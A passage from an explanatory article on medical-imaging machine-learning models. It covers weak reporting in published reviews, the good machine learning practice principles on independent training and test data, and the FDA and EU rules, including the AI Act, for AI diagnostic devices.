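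Poor reporting also makes bias hard to assess. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the older PROBAST tool instead of the newer PROBAST+AI. Many of the papers did not describe their safeguards against leakage or how they tuned their models, so the reviewers expected a full PROBAST+AI assessment to reveal mostly missing information.

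These reviews cover different diseases and types of data, and they can't show whether the latest guidelines have changed anything. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) introduces a scoring system that should make such comparisons easier.

### What the law requires

Reporting guidelines are advice, although a journal can make them a condition of publication. Legal duties usually begin when someone wants to sell a model or use it on patients, and these duties depend on the model's intended purpose.

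In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the British medicines regulator issued ten principles of good machine learning practice. One is that training and test data should be independent, and that developers should consider patients, hospitals and data acquisition as possible links between them. A slice-level split violates this principle. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published its own version of the principles in January 2025.

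In the United States, software that analyses medical images to diagnose disease is a medical device, and a company generally needs the FDA's authorisation to sell it. The agency's guidance documents are recommendations, though the underlying law is binding. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit for devices that use AI, including how they trained and tested the model. A company can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, then update a frozen model within the agreed limits without applying again each time.

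In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already applies to diagnostic software. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess most such software, and the manufacturer must provide clinical evidence. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for these devices, including rules on the quality of training and test data. As passed, the Act applies them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

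None of these rules sets a minimum number of patients for a brain-scan classifier. The manufacturer has to show that the evidence is sufficient for the intended use, which requires a sample-size calculation that counts people rather than slices.
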